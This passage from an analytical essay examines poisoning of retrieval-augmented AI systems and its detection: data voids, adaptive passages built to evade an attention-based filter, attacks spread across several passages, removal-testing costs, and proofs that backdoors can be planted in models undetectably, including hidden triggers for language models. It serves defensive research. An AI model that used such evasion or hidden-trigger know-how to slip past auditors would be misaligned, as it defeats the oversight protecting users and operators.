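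The experiment had no comparison group of well-covered topics. Guerra and colleagues explain that topics differ so much in how easily they can be exploited that a fair comparison would need a separate design. Their results show that a single page can reach users when it has no competition, but not how much competing pages would have helped prevent this.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports an April 2025 test in which researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions about false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. They repeated the questions in sessions in Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported the previous month that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers. The researchers object that NewsGuard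 used obscure questions and counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

By the study's counts, all 34 citations came from the ten questions about narrow claims. The three questions about widely debunked claims, which account for 96 of the answers, produced none. This is consistent with honest coverage crowding out false pages. But three questions are a small sample, and almost all the citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so most of the 21 answers that supported false claims probably had another cause.

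Journalists have reported similar cases. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of researchers posting about it, though posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes a feedback loop between a real company's fictional website and a search engine's unreliable answers. One warning sign was that the phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company matched those of a baklava caterer in Houston and a taxi service near Dallas. A defender in the distinguishing game could not have made that check, because the defender has only the retrieved text.

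An attacker's claim can go unopposed even when its subject is well covered. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Many honest pages discuss deodorant, so this was not a data void in the ordinary sense. But no honest page is likely to say that an unknown brand is bad, and there is no single best deodorant for honest pages to agree on.

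Where sources are this scarce, a warning may be more useful than a detector. A system could require two independent sources before it states a claim without qualification, which would turn the redundancy assumption into a rule. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* similarly proposes that search engines attach warnings to data-void queries and pass those warnings on to chatbots. Either measure would also add doubt to correct answers about obscure subjects. The two-source rule fails if both pages copied the same original or if an attacker published both.

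### Attacks with other aims

The argument also depends on the attacker wanting a particular wrong answer. An attacker might instead want the system to sound hostile towards a company while stating every fact correctly. The facts in the system's answer then match those in most of the single-passage answers, so comparing the answers does not reveal the attack. An attempt to make the system reveal private data may also leave the answer to the user's question unchanged.

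The attention signal also has no clear target in these cases, because it depends on words in the planted passage that state or imply the attacker's answer, and a change of tone may not depend on any particular word.

A passage that changes the tone of a response still influences it, and a leave-one-out test on the whole response might reveal that influence. The result would be hard to interpret, because benign passages can all state that five towers are finished but provide no common standard for how polite a reply should be. Removing an ordinary passage also changes the wording, so a defender would have to measure how much the tone usually shifts when one is removed.

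An attack meant to make the system refuse to answer is easier to fit into the argument. If each benign passage on its own gives the answer 5 and the system replies "I don't know", the defender can see the mismatch as long as they treat the refusal as an answer. The bound then follows as before, with refusal as the target.

### Attackers who know the detector

In most of the cases so far, an assumption fails because of the question or the attacker's resources. An attacker can also stay within every assumption and design a passage to evade the AV Filter. Choudhary and colleagues tested two methods of doing this on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, using 20 queries from each of three question sets. The attack success rate with the filter on ranged from 10% to 35% and averaged 22%.

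The 35% rate is seven successes in 20 queries, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. Choudhary and colleagues also prioritised queries on which an existing attack had already worked without a defence, so the rates would probably be lower for randomly chosen queries.

This selection makes it hard to say how much the attacker gained from knowing the detector. Some of the 22% might have succeeded without any adaptation. For the same models and question sets, when ordinary PoisonedRAG-style passages had succeeded without a defence, the filter failed to remove them 19% of the time. Those passages got past the filter and succeeded on about 7% of all queries, so the threefold difference between 7% and 22% may overstate the benefit of adaptation.

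The selection also weakens the claim that adaptive attacks succeed less often than attacks on an undefended system. On Natural Questions with Mistral, one adaptive method had a 35% success rate, while PoisonedRAG-style passages succeeded on 9% of all 100 queries with no defence. The claim may hold for the selected queries, but the published rates for all queries don't support it.

Preparing a passage was slow, taking 3.3 hours on average and up to about 5.2 hours in the slowest setting. The attacker also needed full access to the model and the exact benign passages that the system would retrieve. The researchers inserted the finished passage directly into the retrieved set, but a real attacker would also have to get it retrieved, and might have to start again if the benign passages changed.

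Choudhary and colleagues call the attacks impractical at scale, which is fair for an attacker who wants to poison thousands of queries. Computing time is a weaker obstacle to poisoning a single valuable query. At 3.3 hours per attempt and a 22% success rate, each success takes about 15 hours on average, or about $45 if a suitable processor costs $3 an hour. The access the attack requires therefore protects the system more than the expense does.

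The results show that an attacker can reduce the trace in attention and still control some answers, so control does not always produce unusually high attention. They don't show that these passages are stealthy as the game defines it. Passing the filter means only that the variance is at most 26.2. A poisoned set with a variance of 25 passes, but a defender who also sees a clean twin with a variance of 12 would still choose correctly. Choudhary and colleagues report no win rates for the adaptive passages and no tests of them against other kinds of detector.

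The comparison of single-passage answers, which doesn't use attention, could still expose such passages wherever most benign passages agree on a different answer.

These attacks targeted models whose own attention the filter could read. For GPT-4o, the filter used Mistral's attention instead and still reduced the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 24% to 7% when all tokens were counted. That is a good result for a substitute model, but it doesn't show how the filter would perform if an attacker designed passages with Mistral in mind.

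### Influence that belongs to a group

A detector that looks for one dominant passage can also miss influence spread over several passages. The attack in *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) spreads its influence this way and had a 72.3% success rate against an attention-based defence on Natural Questions.

An answer can depend on two passages together even when both come from honest documents. For example, working out an architect's age when construction of a building began requires one article for the date of birth and another for the start of construction. A test that has the model answer from each article alone finds no source for the answer, because it depends on both.

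Leave-one-out succeeds here because removing either article makes the answer impossible. It fails when either of two articles can replace the other. Both tests fail when three retrieved passages support a claim and the model repeats a claim only if at least two passages support it.

| How the answer depends on the passages | Effect of removing one | Answer from one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two is enough | None | Each gives the answer |
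| Both of two are necessary | The answer changes | Neither gives the answer |
| Any two of three are enough | None | None gives the answer |

In the last row, no passage has any measurable influence by itself, although the three together determine the answer. The leave-one-out formula extends naturally to a group G:

$$I_G=\log p(y\mid q,S)-\log p(y\mid q,S\setminus G).$$

Suppose the model gives the answer a probability of 0.60 when at least two of the three passages are present and 0.03 otherwise. Each passage alone then has an influence of 0, while any two together have an influence of log 20, or about 3.0. The group's effect cannot be calculated from the individual scores, so a defender has to remove passages together to measure it.

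Four of ten passages may also look unremarkable individually if each receives 15% of the attention, though together they receive 60%. A defender could group the passages by the answer each supports and compare each group's share of the attention with its share of the passages. If the four support the same answer, their group would receive 60% of the attention but make up only 40% of the passages. This avoids trying every possible group, but it works only when each passage states an answer on its own. It would also flag four recent articles that correct six old ones as just as suspicious.

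Zhang and colleagues propose defending against their own attack by isolating the documents. The model answers from each document separately, and the system returns the majority answer, much as in the voting version of Certified Robust RAG. Because the model never reads the documents together, they can't influence it jointly. The defence consistently lowered the attack's success rate across the question sets and models tested, but it markedly reduced clean accuracy on questions that need several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, because it also stops the model from combining honest evidence.

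Letting the model read two passages at a time would restore some of those combinations, but it would give planted passages a larger share of the votes. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and one planted passage is in nine of them, or 20%, twice its share of the set. With three planted passages, 24 pairs contain at least one, which is a majority. If a planted passage controls every pair it belongs to, three are enough to win a vote over pairs. The other seven would still win a vote over single passages if they supported the same answer.

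The defender can avoid this loss of accuracy by examining groups of passages without changing how the system answers. The model reads all the passages, and the defender then removes pairs, triples and larger groups to see whether the answer depends on any of them. An answer can also depend on a clean pair of articles, so the defender still needs to know how often this happens in clean sets. The number of groups to test also grows quickly with the size of the retrieved set.

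## Whether a difference can always be found in feasible time

With ten retrieved passages, a defender can test every small group of them for influence in a few hundred runs of the model. Other differences would take too long to find, however large they are. Choudhary and colleagues end their paper by asking whether an attacker could exploit this by planting a passage that leaves a signal no efficient defender can detect. If such attacks are possible, defences like the AV Filter have a limit that better engineering can't remove.

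### Large differences that are hard to find

A defender with unlimited time could use any test at all. For two distributions P and Q, the statistical difference is the largest gap that any test B can achieve:

$$\Delta(P,Q)=\max_{B}\left|\Pr_{Z\sim P}[B(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q}[B(Z)=1]\right|.$$

In the distinguishing game, the best possible advantage is Δ/2. The definition of stealth covers only efficient tests, so an attack could be τ-stealthy for a very small τ even if Δ is close to 1.

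The planted clique problem shows how a difference can be large but hard to find. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair in a network of a million people know each other. A clique is a group in which everybody knows everybody else, and the largest clique in such a network almost never has more than 40 members. If someone then picks 100 people at random and introduces them all to each other, the network contains a clique that would practically never arise by chance, so Δ is close to 1. But a defender who searched for it by checking every group of 40 people would have to check about 10^192 groups.

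*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reports that, in a network of n people, brute force can detect a planted clique with slightly more than 2 log₂ n members, which is about 40 in the example. Known polynomial-time algorithms are faster, but they need a clique of about √n members, or 1,000, or some fixed fraction of that. Smaller fractions take longer, and Kunisky and Mao's figures imply something like 10^25 steps for the clique of 100. Under the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm works when the clique's size grows more slowly than √n by a factor of some power of n. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but decades of effort have produced no such algorithm.

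### A proof that effective training-data poisoning is detectable

A theorem about a different kind of poisoning suggests that defenders needn't worry about such cases. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on the labelled examples used to train a classifier. In their illustration, the attacker adds a small magenta square to some training images and labels them "airliner". The trained model then mistakes a military jet for an airliner whenever the square appears in the picture.

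Their test compares a suspect dataset with one that the defender knows to be clean:

1. Take an image and one possible label. Compute a p-value for the pair, which is roughly the share of examples in the clean dataset that look at least as strange.
2. Repeat this for every label, and keep the labels whose p-values are above a threshold ε. These form the prediction set.
3. Build a second prediction set from the suspect dataset.
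4. Flag the image if the two prediction sets have no label in common.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since dealing one ace makes the next ace less likely. If an image with its true label is exchangeable with the examples in a dataset, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. For two independent clean datasets, both prediction sets contain it with probability at least (1 − ε)². With ε = 0.05, the test should therefore flag at most 9.75% of clean images.

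Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an image if the clean data rule out the attacker's label and the poisoned data rule out every other label. The two prediction sets then have nothing in common. Their main result, Theorem 3.39, concerns an exchangeable clean dataset D and an effectively poisoned version P. If Z is a labelled example and Γ^ε denotes a prediction set, then

$$\Pr\big[Z\in\Gamma^{\varepsilon}(D)\ \text{and}\ Z\in\Gamma^{\varepsilon}(P)\big]<(1-\varepsilon)^2.$$

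Two independent clean datasets can't produce a probability this low, so the poisoning has left a statistical trace. The test for this trace runs in polynomial time and does better than guessing, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the definition of an effective attack already uses the prediction sets that the test compares. An attack that changes the model's behaviour without separating those sets doesn't count as effective. The paper's reasoning also guarantees a difference only when the attack is effective on more than 1 − (1 − ε)² of the tested images, which is 9.75% for ε = 0.05.

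In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the test missed about 2% of images containing the trigger and wrongly flagged about 1% of clean ones when 0.1% of the training images were poisoned. But the defender had a clean copy of the same dataset that the attacker had poisoned, which would rarely be true in practice.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to a few retrieved passages. It covers attackers who alter existing examples, whereas someone who poisons a RAG database adds new ones. It also assumes a finite list of labels, while a RAG system can give any answer.

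Exchangeability is a further problem because passages about the Sagrada Familia aren't interchangeable with passages retrieved for other questions. The best comparison for one passage is therefore the other nine in its set. With n examples for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 for nine. The defender would have to set ε to at least 0.1, and the guarantee would then allow false alarms on up to 19% of clean items. This also assumes the defender knows the other nine passages are clean. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how much clean data a defender needs.

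### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some tampering is infeasible to detect. It describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could deliver a model that works well and keep a secret key to it. With the key, the company could turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

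The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from one an honest company would have trained. This is the same kind of definition as in the encryption game, which builds on a 1982 paper that Shafi Goldwasser also co-wrote.

If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in any classifier. The model changes its decision when an application contains a valid signature. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the key, so the bank's tests never activate the backdoor. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

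A bank that can read the model's weights might notice the code that checks signatures. For this case, Goldwasser and colleagues used random Fourier features, a method that fills the first layer of a simple network with random numbers and never trains them. The company draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden repeating pattern in one secret direction. Anyone who doesn't know the direction sees ordinary random numbers, but someone with the key can use the pattern to reverse the model's decision. The bank could verify the training data and every training step and still not find the backdoor.

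In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended this stronger result to any neural network, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same way but is very hard to understand. They also described backdoors for language models. These backdoors require a method of hiding messages in ordinary text. They call their constructions purely theoretical.

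In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary image classifiers. Sarthak Choudhary, the first author, also led the work on the distinguishing game for RAG. Their attack adds a faint pattern to some of a trained model's weights and covers it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from a model with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether random-looking data vary slightly more in one hidden direction that involves only a few of the variables. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 against the attack, equivalent to 0.06 on the RAG game's scale.

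Comparing with a noise-only model is a weakness, because developers don't normally release such models. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues reply that the noise alone leaves every prediction unchanged, so any sound detector must accept the noise-only model as clean. But on CIFAR-10 their backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and a defender who knew the original accuracy could use that drop as a clue. The proof describes what happens as networks become very wide, so it may not fully apply at the sizes tested.

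| Source | Models | What the auditor can inspect | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Outputs | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any obfuscated network | Weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions |
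| Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Weights | Sparse PCA |

These proofs are compatible with the theorem on training data because the defender in that theorem has a clean dataset for comparison and tests images that contain the trigger. The bank has no clean model for comparison and no altered application to test. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted through poisoned training data would probably be detectable.

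### The hardness assumptions in 2026

Each of these proofs would fail if somebody found a fast algorithm for the problem it depends on. For random Fourier features, that problem is a version of Learning With Errors (LWE). In ordinary LWE, a solver receives many random vectors a, each with the number

$$\langle a,s\rangle+e \pmod q,$$

where s is a secret vector and e is a small random error. Without the errors, ordinary linear algebra would recover s. With them, no known efficient method can even distinguish the numbers from random ones.

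The backdoor uses a continuous version of LWE. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that an efficient algorithm for the continuous version would also solve ordinary LWE. It would therefore solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. Collins and colleagues built the backdoor with standard scientific software, and their statistical tests found no difference between tampered and clean models. Those tests provide little evidence about other detectors, so the claim of undetectability still depends on the assumption that the lattice problems are hard.

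On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, presenting results that unreleased Claude models found. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems faster than earlier methods when the problems are very large. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* lists variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE among these problems. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE add algebraic structure to LWE, which makes encryption more efficient. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

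That impracticality alone would not protect the backdoor proof, which is also a claim about very large problems. The proof still holds because it relies on lattices without the extra structure. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices.

The case for sparse PCA being hard rests largely on the planted clique conjecture, which has also not been refuted. Kunisky and Mao's September 2026 algorithms work only for cliques proportional in size to √n. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, November 2026) bases a new encryption scheme partly on the conjecture and reports that no known polynomial-time algorithm detects smaller cliques. Kalavasis and colleagues point to candidate constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation, but the security of those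 constructions depends on further unproved assumptions.

### Why a poisoned passage is easier to test than a planted model

This argument doesn't come from any of these papers. A backdoor in a model can stay hidden because the auditor doesn't have the input that activates it. When a RAG system gives a poisoned answer, the defender already has that input. They have the query, the passages and the answer, and can run the model again with some of the passages removed.

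Suppose the attacker planted at most m of the k passages. A defender who tries removing every group of up to m passages will eventually remove exactly the planted ones. If the answer then changes, the defender has measured the planted group's influence. If the system still gives the target answer, the attack didn't control it. An attacker can rewrite a passage to attract less attention, but this can't affect the model's answer once the passage is removed.

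Including the original run, this takes

$$1+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\binom{k}{j}$$

runs of the model. With ten passages, up to four of them poisoned, this comes to 386 runs. At one second per run, that is about six and a half minutes, or less if the defender runs several at once.

For small retrieved sets, then, a defender can feasibly measure the influence of any planted group that controls the answer. This answers Choudhary and colleagues' question only for influence. Other differences between planted and honest passages could still be infeasible to find. Suppose that honest writers choose at random between words such as "finished" and "completed", while an attacker's software makes these choices with a generator that expands a short secret key into a long, random-looking sequence. Given enough text, a defender with unlimited time could try every key and recognise the attacker's work, but a good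 generator makes this infeasible in practice. This pattern of word choices is unrelated to control of the answer.

Distinguishing illegitimate from legitimate influence is harder. If four or fewer passages in a clean set support the answer, removing groups of up to four will usually change it. Removals can also change the answer by accident. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, 385 removals would produce at least one change in 98% of clean sets.

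More computing time doesn't always help a defender tell a lie from a correction. A lone article that reports a sixth finished tower can have exactly the same text in both cases. There is then no statistical difference to find, so without outside information, even a defender with unlimited time could only guess. This holds without any hardness assumption. In other cases, lies and corrections might differ in a way that is infeasible to find. The backdoor proofs neither establish nor rule out this possibility.

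Those proofs offer a closer parallel for a defender who screens documents before any query arrives. A poisoned passage in a database, like a backdoored model, does nothing until the right input arrives, and the defender can't try every possible query on millions of passages. The parallel is imperfect because the defender can usually guess from a passage's subject which queries it targets. Nobody has proved that this kind of screening is infeasible.

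### Limits of the removal argument

The cost rises quickly with the size of the retrieved set:

| Passages retrieved | Groups to remove if up to 10% are poisoned | Groups to remove if up to 40% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 385 |
| 20 | 210 | 263,949 |
| 50 | 2,369,935 | About 1.1 × 10^14 |

At one second per run, the last entry would take about 3.6 million years. The number of groups grows as a power of k when the number of planted passages is fixed, but exponentially when they make up a fixed share of the retrieved set. Choudhary and colleagues' question therefore remains open for large retrieved sets. A cleverer search might find the influential group without trying every group, but it isn't guaranteed to.

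A defender can also limit the influence of poisoned passages without finding them. Answering from each of the k passages separately and counting the answers takes only k runs, however many groups of passages there are. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar defense against backdoors, adding random noise to each input so that small secret changes lose their effect.

If the model samples its answers, a run with a group removed may give a different answer by chance, so each measurement needs repeated runs. A fall in the target answer's probability from 60% to 3% would show up after a few runs, but detecting a fall from 30% to 20% would take roughly 300 runs for each version of the set, or more than 110,000 for all 386 versions. Correcting for the number of comparisons would require even more. A defender who can read the model's token probabilities avoids most of these runs by computing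 the probability of the original answer directly.

The argument also assumes that the defender can run the deployed model. The operator of a system built on a closed model usually can, since removal tests need only the model's answers. An outside investigator who sees only the passages and the final answer has to use a substitute model, whose answer may depend on different passages.

An attacker who had also supplied the deployed model could, in principle, exploit this by writing a passage with a hidden trigger, of the kind Kalavasis and colleagues describe for language models, that changes the deployed model's answer but has no effect on other models. A defender who reran the deployed model without that passage would still see the answer change, but an investigator with a substitute model would see nothing unusual.
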